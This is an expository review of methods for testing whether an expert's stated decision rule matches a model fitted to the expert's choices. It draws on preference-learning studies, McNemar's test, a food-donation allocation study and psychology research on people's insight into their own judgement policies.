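The models differ mainly in what a developer can read from them. For one participant, P4, the learned curves showed that the number of dependents and the number of alcoholic drinks per day mattered most and that past crimes hardly mattered. Going from no dependents to one made far more difference than going from one to two. The years of life a patient would gain counted only if the patient had no dependents. A logistic model found which features were important but missed the threshold and the interaction.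 It was 76% accurate, compared with 78% for the model with learned curves. That gap is too small to show that the curves capture P4's real reasoning, which is unknown.

A simulated decision-maker, DM1, provides a better test because its process is known. DM1 gives one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one to any patient with dependents, and one to any patient who has waited more than six years. It then adds random noise to the difference between the two patients' scores. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds from DM1's choices, while they were hard to see in the logistic model and the decision tree. The two-stage model's accuracy was 76%, compared with 74% for the logistic model and 68% for the decision tree.

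The model's fitted curve for years of life can only approximate one of DM1's rules. Contributions add up in the model, so if a patient who would gain 10 years beats one who would gain 5 by one point, and a patient who would gain 15 beats the one who would gain 10 by one point, then 15 years must beat 5 by two points. DM1 awards only one point when comparing 15 years with 5.

Learned curves let the developer check a stated rule clause by clause. If the curator says that weak evidence never gets through, the curve for evidence should drop steeply at low scores. If the curator says that fame counts "not at all", the curve for fame should be flat. If that curve is instead flat for most authors and rises only for the most celebrated, the developer would know which pairs to show the curator. A single weight of 5 would hide this by spreading the same effect over every author.

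### Priorities that single comparisons cannot show

A model of this kind evaluates each decision separately, however flexible its curves are, so it can miss preferences an expert may have about the whole set of decisions. For example, a curator may want the reading list to draw on several fields, but no single pair of articles can show whether it does.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) represent a person as having several *priorities*, each of which ranks complete decision rules from better to worse. A single comparison can reveal a priority such as "save as many people as possible". Proportionality, equality between recipients and equal treatment of similar cases can depend on what the rule does in other cases.

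Their smallest example has two recipients, a and b, and two equally valuable goods to hand out one at a time. An allocation satisfies equality (a score of 1) if each recipient gets one good, and violates it (a score of 0) if one recipient gets both.

| Where the second good goes | Equality score if a gets the first good | Equality score if b gets the first good |
|---|---|---|
| To a | 0 | 1 |
| To b | 1 | 0 |

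The question "who should get the first good?" leaves out who gets the second. If a person gives equal consideration to both possibilities for the second good, equality supports giving the first to a exactly as much as to b, so it cannot decide the answer. The same is true of the question about the second good. Any other priority, however slight, then decides both answers.

Suppose the person puts 99% of the weight on equality and 1% on favouring a family member, a. Every answer will favour a. A standard learning method will fit the answers perfectly using the family priority alone and recommend giving a both goods. By the person's own weights, that policy scores 0.01, while giving one good to each recipient would score 0.995. Flanigan and Si prove that the answers are compatible with any weight on equality from zero to just short of 100%, so asking more questions would not help.

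A priority that leaves some trace in the person's choices can still be misread. In a variation on another of their examples, the person wants a to receive 55% of the goods and b 45%, and measures a policy by its squared distance from those shares. If the second good goes to b, giving the first to a reduces this distance by 0.6. If the second goes to a, giving the first to b reduces it by 0.4. On balance the person answers a to each question, so the fitted model gives everything to a, although the person wanted a to receive only 55%.

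The proof that equality vanishes assumes that the person treats every possible policy for the other cases alike. A real curator may remember that the last three picks were economics papers and choose something else. The wish for balance then shows up in the order of the picks, but a model of single comparisons will treat that pattern as noise or inconsistency.

Comparisons can capture some concerns with fairness. The Pittsburgh food-donation stakeholders could favour charities in poorer areas when comparing two charities, because poverty was a feature of each charity. A preference for spreading donations evenly over a month would have been harder to express.

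When a curator's stated rule includes a priority about the whole policy, the absence of that priority from the model inferred from the curator's choices is not evidence against it. To test for it, the developer has to ask a different kind of question, such as which of two complete reading lists is better.

### When the expert is undecided

Forcing the curator to choose from every pair also discards information. Suppose two articles differ only in novelty, and one leads by 2 points. The Bradley–Terry model gives the more novel article an 88% chance of being chosen, the same chance it gives B over A. But the more novel article is no worse on any feature, while B leads A only because its 5-point advantage in fame outweighs A's combined 3-point advantage in evidence and novelty. The curator may find the first choice easy and the second uncomfortable.

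Flanigan and Si add up the weighted evidence for each option separately, then look at both the combined total and the difference. A person is indifferent if the total is very small, and in conflict if the total is large but the difference is only a small fraction of it. For A and B, the total is 8 and the difference is 2, a quarter of the total. Someone who needs a lead of 40% of the total before feeling decided would be in conflict over this pair.

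There is some evidence that people are often in such states. Flanigan and Si searched 20 interviews from an earlier kidney-allocation study, each with three comparisons, for signs of indecision. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign, and eight did so on at least two of the three comparisons. The signs included hedging and self-correction, which can also occur when someone is merely thinking aloud, so the count may be too high.

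When people must choose while undecided, the effect on the learned model depends on how they make the choice. Flanigan and Si simulated people who, when undecided, flipped a coin, went by their most important feature or chose the candidate most like themselves. They then fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the choices. The error in its weights reached 14% to 24% of the maximum possible. Its decisions lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available utility on average, as expected from the flat maximum, but 17% to 39% in the worst single case. The distorted weights are more worrying for a developer who wants to compare weights with an expert's stated rule, because a preference for similar candidates, used only to settle hard cases, would look like part of the expert's policy.

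Allowing "undecided" as an answer sharply reduced the number of questions the learner needed in the simulations. Each simulated person weighed five features, and the learner chose each question to be as informative as possible. At moderate levels of indecision, a learner that used the undecided answers reduced the total error in its weights to below 0.05 (on a scale that runs to 2) after roughly 25 questions. A learner given only forced answers still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though those answers followed its assumptions exactly. A learner that discarded the undecided answers had an error of 0.34.

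Undecided answers narrow the range of possible weights because they show that two options are nearly balanced, or that neither has much to recommend it over the other. It made almost no difference whether people said which kind of indecision they felt, so a single "can't decide" button would be enough.

The size of the saving may not carry over to real experts. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, but real people might use the button to avoid effort. Flanigan and Si also caution that the benefit may be smaller if the questions are not specially chosen. At the highest level of indecision they tested, the idealised forced answers did better. Even so, a developer loses little by recording undecided answers. If the curator could not decide between A and B, a forced pick of B is a poor reason to tell the curator that the stated rule is wrong.

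### Keeping the two models apart

A comparison can expose a mismatch only if the developer has not built the same assumptions into both models, so the first precaution is to keep the data for the two models separate. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words and using those descriptions to interpret their comparisons. That may well produce a better single model, and it would help with priorities that comparisons distort. But the curator's own account would then shape the choice-derived model, and agreement between the two models would mean much less. The same problem arises if the curator sees the fitted weights before writing the rule. A developer can still build a combined model after the comparison.

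The list of features needs to come from somewhere other than the stated rule, and it is safer to record whatever the curator could see when choosing. If the developer scores only what the curator calls important, nobody records fame, and the choice-derived model cannot show that it matters. Someone other than the curator should score the articles, without seeing the authors' names, because a curator impressed by a famous name may also rate that author's evidence more highly. E would then include the effect of fame, and fame would raise the article's score in both models.

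The form of the choice-derived model should be flexible enough to represent the stated rule without assuming that the rule is true. To check this, the developer can use the rule-derived model to decide all the cases that the curator decided, then fit a new model to those artificial decisions. The artificial decisions follow the rule perfectly, so any disagreement between the new model and the rule must come from the form of the model or the shortage of cases. No weighted sum with a cut-off can match the curator's if-then rules on every combination of scores, so some disagreements would remain in this test, and the developer would know not to attribute them to the curator.

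## Comparing the two models on new cases

When both models are ready, the expert decides some held-out cases without seeing any predictions. The developer runs the rule-derived model and the choice-derived model on the same cases, then compares their predictions with each other and with the expert's answers. A prediction counts as an "error" in this test when it differs from the expert's answer, although the expert's answer may itself be wrong.

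### Four patterns

When there are only two possible decisions, such as article A or article B, every case falls into one of four patterns. The counts below are invented, for a curator who has chosen between the articles in 100 new pairs.

| Pattern | Rule-derived model matches the curator | Choice-derived model matches the curator | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | Yes | Yes | 70 |
| Only the rule-derived model differs | No | Yes | 14 |
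| Only the choice-derived model differs | Yes | No | 6 |
| Both models differ from the curator | No | No | 10 |

Both models are right on 70 of the 100 pairs. Only the choice-derived model is right on another 14, which brings its accuracy to 84%, and only the rule-derived model is right on another 6, which brings its accuracy to 76%. The gap of 8 points is 14 minus 6, because the other 80 pairs affect both scores equally. If both models had been right on 40 of those 80 pairs and wrong on the other 40, their accuracies would have been 54% and 46%, and the gap would still have been 8 points. In general, if only the rule-derived model is wrong on r of n cases and only the choice-derived model is wrong on c of them, the choice-derived model's accuracy is higher by (r − c)/n.

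When there are two possible decisions, the models disagree on r + c cases, and exactly one model matches the expert on each. With three or more possible decisions, the models can disagree and both be wrong.

Each pattern suggests different causes. If only the rule-derived model differs from the curator, the curator may have left something out of the rule, or the developer may have translated it badly. If only the choice-derived model differs, the curator has followed the stated rule, and the fitted model may have had too few examples or the wrong form. If both differ, the models may lack a feature that the curator used, or the curator may have given an answer they would not give again, which limits how accurate any model can be. The ten pairs on which both models are wrong don't affect the gap, and a search for cases where the models disagree will miss them, but they matter to anyone who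 plans to use either model.

### McNemar's test

A lead of 14 to 6 could be luck. The usual check is a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Its null hypothesis, as Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using H2OML* (2025) explains, is that the two models have the same error rate. If so, each disagreement case is as likely to favour one model as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that r + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed cases did:

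p = 2 × P(at most m heads in r + c tosses), where m is the smaller of r and c

When r and c are equal, p is 1. For the curator, 20 tosses of a fair coin would split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 11.5% of the time, so the lead isn't significant at the conventional 5% level.

For larger samples, a shortcut is to compare (r − c)²/(r + c) with a chi-squared distribution. This is unreliable for small counts. Here it gives p = 0.074, or 0.118 with a standard correction. MedCalc's *McNemar test* uses the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreement cases.

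A result above 5% doesn't show that the models are equally good. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms*, note that the conventional test often has little power to detect a real difference. Suppose the choice-derived model would be right in 70% of all cases where the models disagree. With 20 such cases, the test would have only about a 42% chance of reaching the 5% threshold. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 50 such cases, or 250 pairs if the models disagree on one pair in five. The developer can save the curator work by running both models on a large pool of undecided pairs and asking mainly about the disagreements, but would then learn little about the errors the models share.

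### The food-donation study

The study by Lee and colleagues at 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh is the closest match to the whole procedure. It lasted a year, and 15 participants completed every stage:

1. Each participant spent an hour on 40 to 50 randomly generated comparisons, choosing which of two charities should receive a donation and thinking aloud. The descriptions covered travel time, the type of food, the charity's size and recent donations, and the poverty, income and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood.
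2. An algorithm fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to the answers, with a separate set of weights for each person.
3. In another session, participants wrote a scoring rule by giving points to different levels of each factor. They tried the rule on three to five comparisons and adjusted it.
4. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the choice-derived model.
5. Before reviewing their two models, participants answered 50 new comparisons, the same ones for everybody. These were the held-out cases.
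6. In the review session, which took 60 to 90 minutes, a researcher showed each participant graphs of the two models under neutral names and on a common scale. The researcher then went through every comparison on which the models differed from each other or from the participant, and worked out on paper how each model had scored the two charities. Participants chose the model that best represented their thinking, and only then learned which was which.

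Ten of the 15 chose the choice-derived model, but coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time.

Lee and colleagues report both models' accuracy for 14 of the 15 participants. The other participant, a staff member who chose the choice-derived model, did not answer the extra questions needed to calculate accuracy. In the table, D stands for a donor, F for 412 Food Rescue staff, R for a recipient organisation and V for a volunteer. The last column shows the gap in accuracy between the models as a number of comparisons out of 50.

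| Participant | Choice-derived model (%) | Rule-derived model (%) | Lead of the choice-derived model (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 92 | 68 | 12 |
| D2 | 86 | 68 | 9 |
| R2 | 90 | 76 | 7 |
| V1 | 90 | 76 | 7 |
| D4 | 78 | 68 | 5 |
| R1 | 90 | 80 | 5 |
| V3 | 92 | 82 | 5 |
| R3 | 78 | 70 | 4 |
| F3 | 92 | 86 | 3 |
| R5 | 94 | 92 | 1 |
| R7 | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| V4 | 78 | 82 | −2 |
| V6 | 68 | 88 | −10 |
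| V5 | 56 | 80 | −12 |
| Mean | 83 | 78 | 2.4 |

The choice-derived model was more accurate for ten people and less accurate for three, with one tie. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time, and Lee and colleagues decline to draw a general conclusion from so few people. The difference between the models also varied widely across participants. The choice-derived model was 24 points more accurate for F2 but 24 points less accurate for V5.

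For eight of the 14 participants, the gap between the two models is too small to be significant at the 5% level on McNemar's test. The lead is five comparisons or fewer in each case, and even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.06. F2's gap is significant however the errors overlap. The gaps for V5 and V6 are significant if each participant's two models shared at least one error. Whether the gaps for D2, R2 and V1 are significant depends on how many errors the models shared.

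V5 and V6 show that a model fitted to a person's choices may not describe those choices accurately. Their new answers matched their written rules 80% and 88% of the time, so the fault probably lay in the fitted models. The answers used for training may have been erratic, and Lee and colleagues noticed low accuracy when participants said they were applying their rules inconsistently. The weighted sum may also have had the wrong form. Several participants gave the most points to medium-sized charities, and a linear weight on size can't represent that preference. The researchers added squared terms, which captured such preferences better but slightly lowered overall accuracy, probably because there were more weights to estimate from the same few answers.

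### R2's twelve errors

R2, the shelter and food pantry director, chose his written rules despite their lower score. On 50 comparisons, the choice-derived model made 5 errors (90% accuracy) and the rules made 12 (76%). These totals don't show how many comparisons the models disagreed on, because they may have made some of the same errors.

| Errors shared by both models | Only the rule-derived model wrong | Only the choice-derived model wrong | Disagreement cases | Exact two-sided p-value |
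|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 5 | 17 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0.016 |

The same two accuracies could therefore reflect fairly ordinary luck or a result that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. The overlap in errors also affects which comparisons R2 would have reviewed with the researcher. If the models shared no errors, he would have reviewed 17 comparisons, five of which supported his rules. If the models shared five errors, he would have reviewed 12, including seven that favoured the other model and five on which both models differed from him. Readers can tell these situations apart if a study reports the counts for all four patterns.

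Even the lowest p-value would not have shown that R2 chose the wrong model, because he did not trust his answers to individual comparisons. From his point of view, the rule may have been right and his answer wrong in some of the 12 errors.

### Why participants chose one model over the other

Only R2 cared more about how the model was built than about how closely it represented his beliefs. The other four who chose their written rules thought the rules were better at weighing the factors they cared about and screening out the rest. The models trained on their choices had learned patterns they disagreed with, such as giving steadily more weight to larger charities. Some who chose the trained model liked its finer gradations, since their own rules often moved in steps.

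The test was of little help for F3, the staff member whose rules favoured equity but whose picks favoured short travel times. Her two models made 4 and 7 errors, so the p-value is at least 0.25 however many of those errors they shared. She found her rules appealing as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking, but she chose the trained model because she thought it was more practical. She was deciding which of two policies she wanted, and 50 more comparisons would not have settled that.

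Each model was as accurate for V1, the volunteer who had been inconsistent about the size of charities, as it was for R2, but V1 used the exercise differently. V1 decided in the rule-writing session that size should not matter, then answered new comparisons partly to check whether that principle held up in different situations. The retrained model therefore learned from choices V1 had made with the new rule in mind. V1 also described writing the rules as "robotic".

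The two models were not independent for V1 or for anyone else who retrained. Participants wrote their rules after dozens of comparisons and adjusted them by trying more, and the later comparisons followed the rules. This suited Lee and colleagues, who wanted to help people form a considered view, but it makes for a weaker test of description–intent mismatch, because participants could use their rules and choices to correct each other before the models were compared. The gaps between the models might have been larger if participants had written their rules without practice and the researchers had fitted the other model only to the original choices.

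### A test made of choices

The held-out answers in this study were choices between two charities. This gave the choice-derived model an advantage, because it had learned from answers to the same kind of question, whereas the written rules came from a different task. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment gave a similar advantage to the agent that had seen people's choices, because the test consisted of more choices between lotteries.

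This matters most when the expert's choices contain a lasting mistake. Suppose the curator sincerely wants to ignore fame but is swayed by famous names in 10 of 50 new pairs, and both models are right on the other 40. The choice-derived model has learned the habit and predicts all ten picks. The rule-derived model makes the picks the curator wants to make, so it is scored wrong on all ten. The 10-to-0 split favours the model that repeats the mistake, with a p-value of 0.002, and a larger sample would only strengthen that result.

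A repeated format can also change how people choose. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022), in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, tracked people's eyes as they made 20 choices, each among four products described by six attributes. As the questions went on, people increasingly compared the products on a few attributes and neglected the rest. The researchers then used a model fitted to these answers to predict a choice in a somewhat different format, with six options and higher stakes. When that choice came after the 20 questions, the model predicted it best using only the first six answers, assigning an average probability of 69% to the option people picked. Adding the later answers made the predictions worse.

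A test in the original format would hide this problem, because people would use the same shortcuts in the test as in the training questions. The food-donation participants answered dozens of paired comparisons, then 50 more as a test. Some of the choice-derived model's accuracy may come from habits that participants developed for paired comparisons and would not use when allocating food. This is less of a concern for the staff, who could each handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. Li and colleagues point out that adapting to a repetitive task could bring people closer to their real behaviour if their real decisions are also repetitive.

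The choice-derived model also had the advantage of being more recent for many participants. Lee and colleagues report that these participants had built it last, so it reflected their thinking at the time of the test. If a person's views had changed since writing the rules, only the retrained model could include the change. Some of the ten people who preferred the choice-derived model may therefore have preferred it because it recorded their more recent opinion, rather than because of the method used to build it.

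### When stated preferences win anyway

These advantages do not guarantee that the choice-derived model will do better. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people without programming experience to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each person first labelled 100 test comments "keep" or "remove", then had 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order. One system learned from further labels, another applied rules based on words and phrases, and the third gave GPT-4 a written description.

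The written descriptions generally produced the best filters, even though the filters were tested on the participants' own labels. Precision, the share of removed comments that the person wanted removed, was similar for all three systems. The descriptions had better recall, the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught. The order in which people used the systems made no significant difference.

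The winning filters drew on participants' choices and GPT-4's prior training as well as participants' descriptions, so the result doesn't show that people describe their preferences better than they demonstrate them. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about offensive comments, whereas the label-based system used a much simpler classifier and had only the labels that someone could supply in 15 minutes. Participants could also check their descriptions against sample comments, and some added misclassified comments to their descriptions as examples.

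The study also shows why a comparison should consider the kinds of error each model makes, as well as its accuracy. Participants kept about 65 of the 100 test comments on average, so a filter that removed nothing would have been about 65% accurate. If a curator lists one article in ten, a model that rejects everything will be 90% accurate, and it may score higher than a model that finds most of the good articles but also lets in some bad ones.

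Market research offers similar evidence on choices between products. Companies often use conjoint analysis, which infers the importance of each attribute from people's judgements of products that combine several attributes. The traditional alternative is to ask people directly how much each attribute matters. Netzer and Srinivasan developed a version of direct questioning that asks people to compare attributes in pairs and picks each question to be as informative as possible. In studies of digital cameras and laptops, it predicted people's later choices substantially better than adaptive conjoint analysis did, and it also outperformed traditional direct questioning. A rule-derived model may therefore score poorly because of how the developer asked for the rule, and better questions might have raised its score to that of the model built from choices.

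### Fairer tests

With several experts, the developer can remove the advantage of recency by randomly assigning half to write the rule last and half to make their training picks last. With a single expert, the developer can keep the first version of each model and test it too. If the food-donation researchers had also tested the models fitted to the first 40 to 50 answers, they could have seen whether those models beat the rules too. An advantage that appeared only after retraining would suggest that the participant's views had changed, or that the extra data had helped. Waiting several weeks before the test would also make both models less recent.

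Testing a model in a different format from its training questions reduces the advantage it gets from familiarity. Li and colleagues recommend measuring preferences in several ways and contexts. If a curator trained a model by choosing between two articles at a time, the curator could choose five articles from a pool of 40 for the test. This is closer to the real task, and a shortcut that works only on pairs would help the model less. The developer should choose the format before seeing which model it favours.

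The developer can also vary the wording of the question, asking "Which would you pick?" for a random half of the test pairs and "Which should the reading list's policy pick, and why?" for the other half. If the choice-derived model wins on the first half and the rule-derived model wins on the second, the ranking depends on the wording, and a single accuracy figure would not show this. The second wording isn't neutral either, because asking for a reason encourages the curator to recite the stated rule, but including it shows how much the result changes.

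A developer can also compare what the models would do over many decisions. Lee and colleagues ran such a simulation on 1,760 past donations, although they used it to compare the dispatchers' decisions with those of a single algorithm that combined everyone's chosen models by a vote. The algorithm spread donations more evenly. On the Gini index, where 0 means every charity gets the same number and 100 means one gets everything, its distribution scored 42, compared with 68 for the dispatchers'. The median trip was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

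The same simulation could compare one person's two models. F3 could have looked at five months of donations under her rules and five months under her choice-derived model, with the distances and poverty rates for each. This would reveal priorities for the whole policy, such as an even spread of donations, that single comparisons can miss. But she would make one large judgement instead of 50 small ones, which would leave little data for a statistical test, and her judgement would depend on which summary figures the developer chose to show.

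### The same decision for different reasons

The two models can rank the same article higher for different reasons. Suppose article P has scores of 6 for evidence, 5 for novelty and 1 for fame, and article Q has 5, 5 and 0. The curator's stated rule, 2E + N, scores P higher by 17 to 15, entirely because of evidence. The fitted formula, 2E + N + 5F, scores P higher by 22 to 15, and 5 of those 7 points come from fame. If Q had the famous author instead, the rule would still score P higher by 17 to 15, but the fitted formula would score Q higher by 20 to 17. For weighted sums, the developer can find such cases by multiplying each feature's weight by the difference between the two articles' scores and checking whether the largest contribution comes from a different feature in each model.

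Freedman and Toni (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, using language models in place of human experts. Four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option was low, medium or high on each of four attributes, and the model also had to name the attribute that mattered most. For each model and topic, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic formula to the choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others.

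The fitted formulas predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute that the language model named matched the formula's largest contribution only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches come from wrongly predicted choices. When a formula predicts the wrong option, its largest contribution favours that option, while the language model will normally name an attribute that favours the option it chose, so the two differ. Assuming that the language model always does this, the attributes matched for about 76% of the correctly predicted choices.

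Accuracy on choices was a poor guide to agreement on reasons. For GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning, the formula predicted 86.5% of the software choices, but the reasons matched only 36.8% of the time. For GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning, the formula predicted a similar share of the policy choices (89.0%), but the reasons matched 85.2% of the time.

The stated reason may still be true despite a mismatch, because the formula's weights are estimates, and several sets of weights can predict almost equally well. Freedman and Toni therefore also altered some problems, either hiding one attribute or setting it to medium for both options, to see whether the attributes that the formula ranked highly had more influence on the choice. A developer can run a similar test by showing the curator new pairs with the authors' names and, weeks later, mixing in repeats of some pairs, some with the names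 and some without. If the curator's picks shift towards the less famous authors when the names are removed, but not when they are kept, fame was affecting the choices.

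## How accurately people describe their own choices

When a curator says "fame not at all" but keeps picking famous authors, a developer could draw three conclusions. The curator may be unable to report the weights behind the picks. The curator may know roughly what matters but report it in a form that predicts poorly, such as one round number for each feature. Or the curator may report a usable policy but follow a different one. Better questions could improve the form of the report, but they can't recover weights that the curator has no access to. In the third case, the stated policy may still be the one the curator wants.

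For more than fifty years, psychologists have compared people's accounts of their judgements with the judgements themselves. Their findings have depended a great deal on how they asked.

### Policy capturing

The traditional method, *policy capturing*, starts the same way as fitting a choice-derived model. A judge rates many cases described by the same set of features, which psychologists call cues. A regression estimates how strongly each cue affected the ratings. The judge then says how much each cue mattered, for example by dividing 100 points among the cues, and the researcher correlates these stated weights with those from the regression. Researchers have usually taken a low correlation as a sign of poor self-insight.

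The correlation between stated and fitted weights can hide the mismatch a developer is looking for. The curator's stated weights on evidence, novelty and fame are 2, 1 and 0, and the fitted weights are 2, 1 and 5. If the three scores vary equally from article to article, the stated and fitted weights correlate at −0.72. But researchers normally standardise the fitted weights, adjusting them for how much each score varies. If fame varies only a tenth as much as the other two scores, its adjusted weight is 0.5 and the correlation rises to 0.98, even though the curator is just as wrong about fame.

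Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the research in 1971 and found serious discrepancies between stated and fitted weights (Newell and Shanks, 2014, *Unconscious influences on decision making*). Judges tended to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate their reliance on major ones. A year later, Slovic and colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.34 between stated and fitted weights for 13 professional stockbrokers who had judged stocks on eight variables. The brokers' stated weights varied so much that each variable was the most important one for at least one broker. Many researchers concluded from these early results that judges have little insight into their own policies.

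### Recognising a policy

In a 1989 paper and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), Reilly and Doherty showed participants an array of policies, each displayed as a set of relative weights, and asked them to pick out their own. Participants did this far better than chance, and Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight". Yet the usual correlation between the weights participants stated and the weights fitted to their judgements was poor to moderate, as in earlier research. For almost every participant, the fitted weights also predicted judgements left out of the fitting better than the stated weights did.

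People who knew nothing about their own weights could not have picked them out so often. These results therefore suggest that people can report their weights, but in a form that predicts poorly. A developer who asks for points out of 100 gets weights in this form, so the rule-derived model will do badly even if the expert has real insight.

Doctors did less well on a similar test. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries and colleagues, 2000) reports on 32 British family doctors who had decided whether to prescribe medicines, such as cholesterol-lowering drugs, to 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 cues. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including their own, and chose the three that seemed closest to their own policy. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is the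 rate we would expect if about three in ten doctors always recognised their own policy and the rest guessed.

The doctors also looked at 12 charts of stated weights and found their own 50% of the time. They were no better at recognising their stated weights than their fitted policies, so failing to recognise a fitted policy is weak evidence that a doctor is unaware of it. Recognising one is also limited evidence of awareness, because the test only requires doctors to know how they differ from their colleagues. If the whole profession overlooked its reliance on one cue, every chart of a fitted policy would include that reliance, and a doctor could choose the right chart without noticing it.

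In a second study, Harries and colleagues recorded which information 30 family doctors selected when deciding on a prescription. The doctors' selections resembled their ratings of what had influenced them, but not the weights fitted to their decisions. The doctors may have known what they paid attention to without knowing what changed their decisions. Similarly, a curator who reads every methods section closely might sincerely rate evidence as very important, even if the methods section rarely changes the pick.

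### Why stated weights predict badly

Some of the gap between stated and fitted weights arises because judges usually state their weights only once, at the end, while the regression uses all the hundreds of cases they have rated. Suppose a judge's stated weights would correlate at 0.5 with a second set of stated weights, and the fitted weights at 0.8 with a second fitted set. Even if the judge had perfect self-knowledge, the expected correlation between stated and fitted weights would be only about 0.63, the square root of 0.5 × 0.8.

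The timing of the question also affects how accurately people describe their choices. Evans and colleagues (2003) taught people to predict whether fictional job candidates were suitable from their scores on several ability tests, and concluded that much of this learning was unconscious. Newell and Shanks object that participants rated the tests only after 40 further predictions without feedback. Participants also did three such tasks in a session, with the tests labeled A to F each time, so they could easily have confused one task's tests with another's. When Lagnado and colleagues (2006) instead asked people after every prediction how much they had relied on each cue, the answers correlated strongly with the fitted weights. A developer could likewise ask the curator about each pick right after it is made.

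The word "importance" is also ambiguous. A doctor who says that blood pressure is important may mean that it predicts disease, that doctors ought to consider it, or that it influenced the doctor's last hundred prescriptions. Only the third meaning should match the weight fitted to the doctor's choices.

Artificial cases can also make a person's accurate account of their judgments look inaccurate. Researchers often remove the correlations between cues to get more precise weights. Newell and Shanks repeat an example from Harries and colleagues, in which a doctor judges hypertension from either excess weight or blood pressure, since real patients tend to have both or neither. If the hypothetical patients often have only one, switching between the two cues produces a moderate fitted weight for each, even though the doctor rates both as highly important. Reilly and Doherty found a closer match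 between stated and fitted weights when they kept the natural correlations. The developer has to accept either less precise weights or less natural decisions.

The regression may also misdescribe the judge. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a self-insight study tries to recover the same policy twice, once by statistics and once by asking the judge, and that either attempt can fail. In his example, a formula used seven cues to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. When he analysed the formula's outputs as if they were a person's judgements, the regression detected only five cues. A person who had used all seven and said so would have seemed to exaggerate the number of cues they used.

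Interviews can do better than point allocations. Ikomi and Guion (2000) used structured interviews to get 19 flight instructors to state their policies. Newell and Shanks report that for 12 of the instructors, the stated policies predicted their judgements better than the fitted weights did. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time, so the result is not clear evidence that the stated policies were better. But in Reilly and Doherty's studies, the stated weights predicted worse than the fitted weights almost every time. The tasks and participants also differed between the studies, so the interviews may not explain all of the improvement.

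### Choosing homes and films

Many older studies assumed that everybody adds up weighted features. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, dropped that assumption in five studies with 1,144 participants in total. Three tested people on their own choices, and two tested outside observers.

In the first three studies, each person made 100 choices, each between two rental homes or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The homes were hypothetical, but the films were real, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but didn't tell them they would have to report it.

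Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute on a 100-point scale, ticked the attributes they had considered and named the one they had used most. They also said how far each of three shortcuts described their choices:

- going by a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute they considered
- noting only which option was better on each attribute, and not by how much

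These shortcuts can be combined or left out to give six strategies, one of which is the ordinary weighted sum. Morris and colleagues calculated the probability of each strategy given each person's choices, then used those probabilities to average the fitted weights across strategies. In a test with simulated decision-makers, the procedure identified the correct shortcuts at least 80% of the time. Only 40% of the real participants appeared to use the ordinary weighted sum.

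| Measure | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average gap between reported and fitted weights (scale from −1 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
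| People who reported the whole strategy correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These correlations are much higher than the stockbrokers' 0.34. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute and only had to name it to get a perfect score, but the correlations remained high without them.

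Participants were much less accurate about their strategies. They clearly did better than guessing, which would have been right about 17% of the time, but more than half got at least one shortcut wrong. Such an error can make a rule-derived model predict the wrong choice even if its weights are right. Suppose a curator correctly says that evidence counts double, but only notices which article is better on each score. One article has 9 for evidence and 2 for novelty, and another has 8 and 7. The formula 2E + N gives the second a higher total, 23 to 20. But the curator gives the first article two points for better evidence and the second one point for greater novelty, and picks the first.

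Morris and colleagues tested whether people merely infer their weights from their own behaviour by pairing each of 421 observers with an earlier participant. Each observer saw all of that participant's options and choices, then estimated the person's weights and strategy, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers' estimates correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the participants' own reports. The participants were also 24% to 35% more likely than the observers to identify the right strategy. They had some knowledge that the observers could not get from the choices, perhaps through introspection or from memories of earlier decisions, and either would be useful to a developer.

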